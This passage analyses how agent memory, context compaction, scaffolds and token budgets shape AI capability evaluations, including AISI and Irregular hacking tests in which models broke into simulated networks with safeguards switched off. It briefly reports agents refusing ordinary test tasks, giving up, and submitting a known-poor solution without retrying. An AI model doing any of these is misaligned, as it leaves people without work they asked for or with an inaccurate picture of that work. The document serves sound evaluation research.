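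Frontier models are also robust to compaction on many tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent program with compaction thresholds ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuild existing programs (ProgramBench) or train small language models (PostTrainBench). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, each did about as well at every threshold. At the lowest threshold, the OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

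GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was more sensitive to early compaction. It scored 0.38 on PaperBench when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. These scores come from only three papers with two runs each, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

Salle and colleagues argue that compaction does less harm on such benchmarks because the agent's work stays on disk. An agent that forgets how its half-finished program works can open the file. This may also be why saving the complete history to a searchable file didn't improve any model's performance. Information that exists only in the conversation is more easily lost. ProgramBench sets three rules against cheating, and the first summary omitted about one of them on average, even though the summary prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. A score based on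 whether the program works wouldn't necessarily reveal the omission.

*You don't need long context* (2026) similarly reports that frequent compaction left the accuracy of frontier closed models broadly unchanged on six benchmarks of long tasks, even when the rule was simply to compact whenever the conversation reached a set length.

### Memory compared with none

In all of these compaction experiments, the agent in the comparison condition kept at least a recent record of its work. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 40 six-step shopping tasks in which later choices depend on earlier products, prices and preferences. Its baseline was harsher because the model saw the general background and the current question at each step, but nothing from earlier steps. In the memory conditions, a separate system stored each question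 and answer and returned up to three records at the next step. Each model attempted every task three times in each of four conditions, giving 1,440 observations.

The models completed 23.8 per cent of the steps without memory. They completed 31.6 per cent with Mem0, which extracts facts from past exchanges and searches them, and 31.1 per cent with Hindsight, which also stores and recalls past exchanges. With Acontext, which turns past sessions into descriptions of skills, they completed only 26.1 per cent. The paper describes that last gain as statistically significant in its results but not in its discussion.

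No run completed all six steps without memory, and only 1.4 per cent did with the best memory system. Memory helped the models get further but did not make them reliable, so a test that counted only complete successes would have shown almost no effect.

The first step serves as a useful check, because there was nothing from the task to remember yet, and none of the systems made a reliable difference there. Gains appeared later, although not at every step. However, the study lacks the most natural comparison, which is leaving the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. Six short exchanges would fit easily in any of these models' context windows. The results therefore show that retrieval is better than having no record of earlier steps, but not that it is better than an ordinary conversation record.

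### A study in which memory never helped

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task with a memory tool and three without. Scores included partial credit for completed parts of a task. On the two longest groups of tasks, which would take a person at least half an hour each, the tool helped none of the models, and they classed its effect as harmful for six and neutral for four. The largest drops in score were from 0.85 to 0.71 for Kimi K2.5 and from 0.71 to 0.58 for Mistral Small 3.2.

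The memory was a scratchpad to which the agent could add notes at any time. On every turn, the harness inserted all the notes into the instructions, but in both conditions it also sent the conversation history, so the notes mostly repeated text that the model could already see. The agents without the scratchpad could still take notes, because they had tools for writing and reading files.

Tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes were short for the agents. A document task of that length might need only four to eight tool calls, and a programming task 15 to 25. The harness limited the model's output to 2,048 tokens per step and each tool result to 4,000 characters, about 1,000 tokens. At about 3,000 tokens per step, 25 steps would produce at most about 76,000 tokens. The harness also stopped any attempt that used more than 120,000 input tokens. This design did not require the agent to keep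 working after its record had outgrown a large context window, which is the situation that compaction and notes files are meant for.

The scratchpad also left agents fewer steps and tokens for the task, because writing a note uses a step and the note then takes up space on every later turn. Suppose the 120,000-token limit counted text again each time the agent reread it, and an agent added 500 tokens per turn. It could take 21 turns without a scratchpad. With 1,000 tokens of notes inserted each turn, it could take 19. If it spent four of those writing notes, 15 would be left for the task. Khanal and colleagues blame this kind of overhead for the losses, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

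### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict disappears once the comparison conditions are taken into account.

| Comparison | What the agent had without the added or improved memory | Change in result |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Kimi K2.7 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Its full record, until the window filled and the run ended | 1.30 to 2.23 times faster code |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at max effort (ARC Prize) | Its own notes | 62.7% to 98.6% |
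| Shopping tasks, Mem0 (Waseem and colleagues) | Nothing from earlier steps | 23.8% to 31.6% of steps |
| Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.6 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Its full record | 59.2% to 61.4% |
| Long tasks, ten models (Khanal and colleagues) | Its conversation history | No change, or a loss of up to 0.14 |

In the first three rows, the agent would have had to stop or do without information it needed if it had not had the added memory. In the last two rows, the agent still had its record, and more elaborate memory made little difference or lowered performance.

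Task length relative to the window therefore explains a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues' work is the best evidence, because they used the same compaction method on short and long tasks. A KernelBench run can exceed a million tokens, which they put at 15 to 70 times the length of a typical run on Terminal-Bench or on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix. A typical run on either of those two is therefore roughly 14,000 to 67,000 tokens long and fits easily in a modern window. Compaction can make such a run cheaper, but the run would not fill the window and stop early without it.

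Length is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.4 went through many compactions on PaperBench without a measurable loss in performance, because it could recover most of what it needed from its files. In other tasks, the lost information can't be recovered this way. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a GPT-5 agent that summarised its input as it went scored 70.5 on a web-research test but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Evaluators therefore have to consider both whether the run will exceed the context window and whether the information that drops out is available elsewhere.

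The design of the memory also matters. In the shopping tasks, Acontext returned more records per run than Mem0, but by the study's automatic measure the models used only 15 per cent of them, compared with 84 per cent for Mem0. *AgentSpec* (2026) swapped memory modules in and out of agents that plan deliveries in a simulated world, and found that memory helped only when it was well structured. In *AutoMem* (2026), an agent playing a dungeon game could at first only add to its map file, which filled up with duplicate entries for the same squares. After a redesign of the memory files, a model with 32 billion parameters outperformed one with 72 billion on a set of long games. Khanal and colleagues' scratchpad resembles *AutoMem*'s original map file, since the agent could add notes but had no tool for removing them.

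The timing of compaction is also part of the design, and *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two ways to time it badly. If the harness waits until the context window is nearly full, the model works among old and mistaken material for many steps. If the harness compacts at fixed intervals, it may do so in the middle of a subtask and erase details the model is about to use.

The effect of a memory design can depend on the model. When Salle and colleagues removed old reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no clear loss. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, both OpenAI models did much worse but Opus 4.6 did not. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a result from one pairing of model and memory system holds for another.

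A model's strength alone predicts little about how much memory will help it. Wu and colleagues found larger gains for the weaker Sonnet 4.5 than for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found larger gains for the stronger Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8. In the shopping tasks, Mem0 raised GPT-5.5's score from 17.8 to 34.3 per cent and Opus 4.8's from 30.6 to 37.8 per cent, but left Gemini 3.5 Flash's at about 23 per cent. Among the ten models Khanal and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.5 was one of the three strongest, yet memory lowered its score the most. MiniMax M2.5 was about as strong, and its score did not fall.

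Differences in who manages the memory may explain part of this pattern. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, a strong model decided what to store and when to mention it, so the weaker agent had more to gain. In Slay the Spire, each model had to manage its own files, which takes skill. This explanation fits those two results, but it is a guess because no study has given the same models both kinds of memory on the same tasks. It also doesn't explain the Gemini 3.5 Flash result.

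The evidence for training in the use of memory is firmer, because researchers can compare a model before and after training. Wu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model to supply reminders to a larger open-weight agent. Before training, its reminders lowered the agent's average score on a set of command-line tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After the researchers trained the model on examples and then by trial and error, its reminders raised the score to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, which wasn't part of the training, the trained model raised the agent's score from 37.6 to 41.1 per cent. These differences are small (three tasks on Terminal-Bench), but the change from lowering the agent's score to raising it is what one would expect if using memory is a skill.

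*CompactionRL* (2026) found a similar effect for summaries. It trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air to work with at most 80,000 tokens in view, relying on summaries of its earlier context, and another to work in an uncut window of 160,000 tokens. The first copy scored higher on both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, even when the second could use its full window in the test. So a shorter window isn't necessarily a handicap for a model trained to work with one.

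Training may also explain some of GPT-6 Astra's gap on ARC-AGI-3, since the Standard harness removes the retained reasoning and summaries that OpenAI's models train with. But ARC Prize tested only the finished model, so its results can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the Provider Adapter preserving more information.

Khanal and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence against adding a scratchpad to an agent that can already see its whole history. It is weak evidence about whether a scratchpad would help a newer model, trained to manage its own context, on a task that fills the context window several times over.

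## How much do whole agent programs differ, and is memory the reason?

Few experiments vary only an agent's memory. Most evidence about agent set-ups comes from swapping whole scaffolds, which changes the prompts, tools and control loop as well as the memory. Critics of capability tests often argue that an evaluator's simple scaffold must understate what a model can do in a polished coding product such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and these comparisons are relevant to that claim.

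### Commercial coding agents against METR's scaffolds

In February 2026, METR checked whether this criticism applied to its own measurements by comparing the two general-purpose scaffolds it mostly uses, ReAct and Triframe, with Codex and Claude Code. ReAct is the basic agent loop. In Triframe, before every action, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the top-rated one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan next steps. Both products have much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and their developers have optimised them for their own models.

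METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need to do it, at which an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need for each task. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes.

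METR used a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in 14.5 per cent, so Triframe probably did slightly better, but that difference isn't statistically significant either.

A token budget that was too small might have hidden an advantage. METR gave each model the same budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's scores in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by the end of the budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

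This check is the part of the study most relevant to memory. The agent described earlier adds 4,000 tokens per turn to a 200,000-token window and compacts to 20,000. If the budget counts repeated text, 8 million tokens are enough for one compaction and 32 million for six. But METR doesn't report how many runs filled the window, and it didn't repeat the ReAct measurement with the larger budget. The check shows that more tokens helped Claude Code little on these tasks, but it doesn't establish which scaffold works better on very long runs.

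The transcripts show some possible reasons why the products did no better. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may have a strong drive to tick items off a list and an aversion to unticking them. A to-do list is a simple form of memory, so memory may have kept the agent committed to a poor decision here. In another task, which allowed a limited number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 several times used up most of its queries in an automated script without printing the results. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Both products mostly serve people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone.

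The study is better evidence against a large advantage than against a modest one. METR thinks both products could do moderately better with extra prompting not to give up early. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in Codex, though METR doubts that switching would more than double the time horizon. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement. All of these models are now at least a year old. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it now chooses a scaffold for each new model using a small set of development tasks, from options that include Claude Code and Codex.

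### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Other comparisons have found large differences between scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes HAL, a public leaderboard that records accuracy and cost and runs some benchmarks under more than one scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent reproduces published computational research, a scaffold written for the benchmark beat HAL's general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised scaffold won 11 of 12. Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent with the specialised SWE-Agent and 34 per cent with the general scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent.

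Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's data for 18 models. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

Changing the scaffold also changed how models ranked on some benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, two models had only a 58 per cent chance of keeping the same order under both scaffolds. On CORE-Bench Hard, models that ranked high under the specialised scaffold tended to rank low under Claude Code. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order stayed largely the same.

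Whether a scaffold helps also depends on the model. Gundlach and colleagues compared the general scaffold on GAIA with one designed for web research. With the research scaffold, some models became cheaper to run and more accurate, while others became less accurate, more expensive or both. On ScienceAgentBench, however, a scaffold that lets the agent debug its own code made every model tested cheaper and more accurate.

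Gundlach and colleagues also describe an older measure of such gains, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that some techniques matched the improvement from 10 to 100 times as much training compute, and that LATS, an agent scaffold from that year, matched about 10 times. In 2024, METR got a more modest result on 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, while METR's better tools and prompts, together with a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step, added only 8 points, which could have been chance. METR couldn't test methods like LATS because they need several submissions with feedback on each, which its tasks didn't allow.

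### Three scaffolds on GAIA

HAL collected scaffolds from many sources. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) is a more controlled comparison. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models on the same 139 questions, three times each, under three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that could send an answer back for revision. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. All the models ran with reasoning switched off.

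| Accuracy on the 86 harder questions | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 1 point |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 4 points |

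The main finding is the 28-point difference for Opus 4.7 between ReAct and the scaffold with a rater. These figures leave out attempts that a software fault ended early. The fault affected only Anthropic's models, and only in the two planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as failures, the difference falls to 14 points.

The tools also differed. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of the search tool the others used, and it had no text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the combined effect of the tools and the control loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so the last column gives the cleanest evidence about the control loop. Changing the loop made almost no difference to Opus 4.7 and a very large difference to Haiku 4.5.

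This matters for one of Starace's conclusions, that stronger models aren't less sensitive to their scaffolds, because it depends heavily on the ReAct column. When the scaffolds have equal tools, the weakest model is by far the most sensitive. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software upgrades, shows a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3 per cent in one scaffold and 32.2 per cent in another, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points. Both Opus 4.6 scores are far below the maximum, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the small gap between them.

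### Where the large differences come from

How much an agent program appears to help depends on the baseline. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no advantage over ReAct on METR's tasks, but Zhang and colleagues cite a rise from 45.9 to 55.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when Claude Code replaced the SEAL leaderboard's harness, though the tasks also differed. METR had a strong baseline for each model, since preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's general scaffold as their baseline, which makes the agent take every action, even a web search, by writing Python code. They acknowledge that their results are relative to this choice, and that the other scaffolds would have looked much better against a baseline without tools.

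In the coding study *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, none of the three harnesses gave any of the four models a higher success rate than the simple baseline, mini-swe-agent. Across the twelve comparisons, success rates were 0 to 29.3 points lower than the baseline's, and five of the losses were too large to attribute to chance.

The measured gap also depends on how many scaffolds are tested, because each addition is another chance to include a very good or very bad one. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tried seven scaffolds on 350 coding tasks and found a gap of up to 24.3 points between the best and worst for a single model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tried three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Scores differed between scaffolds by less than 2 points for two of the three models and by 7.5 points for the third. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation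 in whether an attempt succeeded. It had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

Some scaffolds include knowledge specific to one benchmark. The specialised scaffold for CORE-Bench, for example, has prompts about reproducing research, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark because its worked examples included questions from the benchmark, so its score would have reflected leaked answers rather than a better way of running the agent.

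A model may also do better in a scaffold that its developer used in training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is one reason Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, though their data can't confirm it. METR's near-tie for Opus 4.5 is evidence against a large general effect. A model may still do worse in a product built for another developer's models. In the BOBA study, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of 58 chains of coding requests in mini-swe-agent and 31 in OpenAI's Codex. Training is only one possible explanation, because the programs differ in many other ways.

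The studies reach different conclusions about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. After controlling for cost and benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance. But strong models tend to be expensive, so controlling for cost may remove some of the difference between models. Most of their scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark.

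In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and attributed 53 per cent of the variance in ability to the model and 38 per cent to the scaffold. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data couldn't properly separate the two. When Bulut kept only the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models, the model's share rose to 81 per cent and the scaffold's fell to 14 per cent, with 5 per cent for the particular pairing of model and scaffold. With so few runs, the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. But Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 143 runs, gave a similar split of 88 per cent for the model, 8 per cent for the scaffold and 4 per cent for the pairing.

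### None of these studies isolates memory

Memory may account for some of these differences, but no study here tested the same scaffold with and without a particular memory feature. Gundlach and colleagues list context and memory management among a scaffold's parts, but say their data are too coarse to separate each part's contribution. HAL includes one scaffold built around memory retrieval, for competitive programming problems, but Gundlach and colleagues' analysis has only one comparison on that benchmark.

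METR's near-tie therefore doesn't show that memory is useless. If better handling of a full context window raised Claude Code's success rate by 5 points and sticking too closely to plans lowered it by 5, its score would match ReAct's even though memory had helped. Likewise, Starace's 28-point gain doesn't show that memory is valuable, since the search tool or the rater could have produced it.

Many of the tasks also had little need for memory. Of the 6,255 attempts that Starace planned, only 33 failed because the prompt had become too long, and most of those used Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 in ReAct used the most tokens on the harder questions, averaging 1.3 million per attempt, counting repeated text, over about 30 tool calls. That is roughly 45,000 tokens in context per call, less than a quarter of Haiku's 200,000-token window. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a 2026 study of chance variation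 between runs, both scaffolds kept the entire conversation, so compaction couldn't have caused a difference between them.

*ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research, also tried Claude Code and Codex. It describes both as better at managing context and using tools than the study's own scaffold, but overall performance and the main obstacles remained similar. This suggests that context management wasn't what limited the agents, though the tools changed at the same time and the two products ran different models.

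Evaluators can reasonably cite the METR result to defend using a simple scaffold on tasks like METR's, which include some hacking. The result gives much less support for leaving out compaction when runs exceed the context window. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, a different set of memory features raised the same model's score by about 36 points, a gain that could not have been predicted from comparing average scaffolds.

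Memory did affect the scores in Starace's experiment, but accidentally, through a software fault. Starace links the fault to compaction, which had removed earlier tool calls containing web addresses. When the agent later tried to fetch a page, Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library didn't recognise, and the attempt ended. This affected 314 attempts, about 5 per cent of those planned. Without the logs, these failures would have looked like evidence that planning scaffolds work poorly with Anthropic's models.

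## What happens in hacking tests when a run outlasts the context window?

Most of what evaluators know about very long runs comes from hacking tests. In 2025 AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a program or system to find hidden text, the flag. Nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, exceeded the model's context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

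Whether a run reached the token cap or filled the context window first depended on the model. If the cap counted repeated text, an agent adding 4,000 tokens per turn would reach it after about 35 turns, with 140,000 tokens in its context. A model with a 200,000-token window would never fill it, so compaction would make no difference. Without compaction, a model with a 100,000-token window would have to stop after 25 turns, having used only 1.3 million tokens. One of the nine models had an unusual spread of transcript lengths, which AISI attributes partly to its shorter context window.

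The scaffold sent earlier messages back to the model but not its hidden reasoning. Three of the models wrote some of their reasoning as comments in Python scripts, and those comments stayed in the record.

These limits probably seemed harmless at the time. Most transcripts ran to between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. Many of the long failures also had causes other than memory that a larger budget would not have fixed. One model refused to do the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts, and three others tended to give up partway and write long messages of resignation.

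### The experiment with 50 million tokens

Larger budgets began to matter with the models released in November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each organisation tested the November 2025 models and older ones on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI gave its agents compaction so that they could use the larger budget, and Irregular took a similar approach.

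Without compaction, few agents could have used budgets of this size. A run of 1,000 turns fits in a 200,000-token window only if each turn adds an average of 200 tokens or fewer. If the context reread on each turn counts toward the budget, an agent could use 50 million tokens in the same window only by adding about 400 or fewer per turn. The output of a single command is often longer than that.

Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on AISI's tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points.

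Earlier models mostly levelled off quickly because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that an agent breaking into a network has to remember the layout, its own actions and how the systems responded, and that it can lose important details as the context window fills. On Irregular's hardest self-contained tasks, success rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 per cent by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, better training data and changes to scaffolds and tools, and it used different scaffolds for different measurements.

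AISI and Irregular's joint experiment can't separate these causes either, because it didn't compare agents with and without compaction at the same budget. AISI acknowledges that it can't determine precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. But it notes that newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a long run depends on the model. So compaction made the long runs possible, but nobody knows how many of the late successes a cruder method, such as dropping old messages, would also have produced.

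The sample shows that a larger budget helps, but it is too small to give precise success rates. AISI warns that the curves and their plateaus could shift with more data.

The long runs were fairly cheap. At the 50-million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The expense comes from the number of runs. Testing one model ten times on each of 71 tasks, as in the 2025 study, would cost about $7,100 at AISI's average.

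### How an early stop can hide a dangerous result

AISI gives an illustration of what is at stake: a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount, the 25-point gain works out at 5.4 points per doubling. With a budget of *T* million tokens, the success rate is then:

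success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(*T*/2)

Suppose a developer decides that a success rate of 20 per cent calls for stronger safeguards. That is 15 percentage points above the model's rate at 2 million tokens. Closing the gap takes about 2.8 doublings of the token count, so the model reaches the threshold at about 14 million tokens.

An agent that adds 4,000 tokens per turn fills a 200,000-token window after 50 turns. By then it has used 5.1 million tokens in total, because each turn processes the whole context again. If the run stops there, the formula gives a success rate of 12 per cent, and the evaluator would report that the model is below the threshold. Raising the official budget to 50 million tokens would not change this, because the scaffold would still end each run at turn 50.

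The stopping point also depends on how much text each turn adds. If the agent added only 1,400 tokens per turn, it could use about 14 million tokens before the same window filled, just enough to reach the threshold. Two evaluators with the same model, window and budget could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one had tools with longer output.

Real results would be noisier than this. With 40 attempts, a measured success rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, which is more than the gain from a doubling. The evaluator could say only that the model probably crosses the threshold between 6 million and 31 million tokens.

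### Cost per success

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as larger budgets allow more successes, then rises again as extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends finding the budget where the cost per success is lowest, to get a good estimate of ability without overspending.

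The same illustration can be used to check this advice. AISI's average of $10 per run at the 50-million limit is 20 cents per million tokens of budget. Suppose that shorter runs cost the same per token:

| Token budget | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3% | $0.30 | $11 |
| 3 million | 8% | $0.60 | $7 |
| 5.1 million | 12% | $1.02 | $8 |
| 14 million | 20% | $2.80 | $14 |
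| 50 million | 30% | $10.00 | $33 |

The cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8 per cent of the time. An evaluator who set the budget there would measure a success rate well below the 20 per cent threshold. The minimum cost is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but on a curve like this one, the success rate at that point is a poor guide to the most a model can do.

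The table also suggests an objection to long runs. An attacker could use the 50 million tokens of one long attempt to make about 17 attempts of 3 million tokens each. If each short attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the single long run. An attacker who could start again would therefore have little need for an agent that can remember a long run.

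That calculation assumes every task is equally hard. If the 8 per cent average comes from a few easy tasks that the agent nearly always solves, repeating the hard ones won't help. AISI's results suggest some tasks need long runs. One is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, no model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An attacker who made many short attempts, each starting from nothing, would have failed every time.

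### Why a low cap is still in use

AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token cap only for tracking models' time horizons on hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the cap and a simple scaffold to keep results comparable over time, which AISI says understates what the models can do. In its cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would improve further with more.

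The cap makes comparisons easier, since runs that short rarely need compaction and the choice of memory system hardly matters. But newer models gain more from long runs, so a low cap understates their ability more and makes progress look slower. The Decoder reports that AISI estimated that the time horizon of frontier models doubled every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million. For the frontier as a whole, the estimated time horizon was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million.

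However, a task that takes a person all day doesn't always require a long run from an agent. AISI's set includes six tasks that it estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A strong enough model may finish before it fills its context window, so it is risky to assume that a test needs compaction just because the task takes humans a long time. Evaluators can check by counting how many runs fill the window.

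AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets to find the point where more tokens stop extending what a model can do. But if memory is poor and every run ends because the context window is full, results at 10 million and 50 million tokens will be identical, and the flat curve will look like a limit of the model.

### Zero Energy

The hardest published test of this kind is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI finished in 2026. AISI planted a weakness for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

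AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports median run times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, with median costs of $168 and $429. If an agent took one turn per minute and added 4,000 tokens each time, it would produce 3.7 million tokens of new text in 15.4 hours and about 10 million in 42.6 hours. Either total would overflow even a million-token context window several times. The real totals could be much lower, since agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish, but the scaffold probably had some way to shorten or store the earlier record.

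The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), doesn't mention context management or token limits, so the headline result can't show how much memory contributed.

This matters little for the two models that succeeded, because they broke into the network with whatever memory they had, and better memory could only strengthen the conclusion that they can do it. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. To interpret its failures, a reader would need to know whether its runs ended because it had no approaches left to try, reached a limit or lost information it had found.

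Newer models may also need less memory for the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that successful runs with GPT-6 Astra cost substantially less than those with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. A shorter run loses less information to compaction, so part of the difference between model generations could come from shorter runs rather than better memory.

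### Outside hacking

AISI was cautious about extending its findings to software engineering, noting that METR's results suggested the gains at high budgets might not hold for all software tasks. Its later work did find gains at smaller budgets. The Decoder reports that success on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, rose by about 25 per cent when the token budget increased from 1 million to 10 million, but this leaves open what happens at 50 million.

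Machine-learning research also seems to reward longer runs. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr) says the first graphs from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research tasks, showed persistent improvement over time, even with models from 2024. But a diagram in METR (2026) shows agents' scores levelling off faster than people's when both spend more, and METR considers this accurate for most tasks today.

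Feedback may explain some of the differences between fields. AISI found that more compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running a program. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, every model's performance levelled off within the standard budget. A memory system that lets an agent work longer won't help on tasks where extra work doesn't improve the answer.

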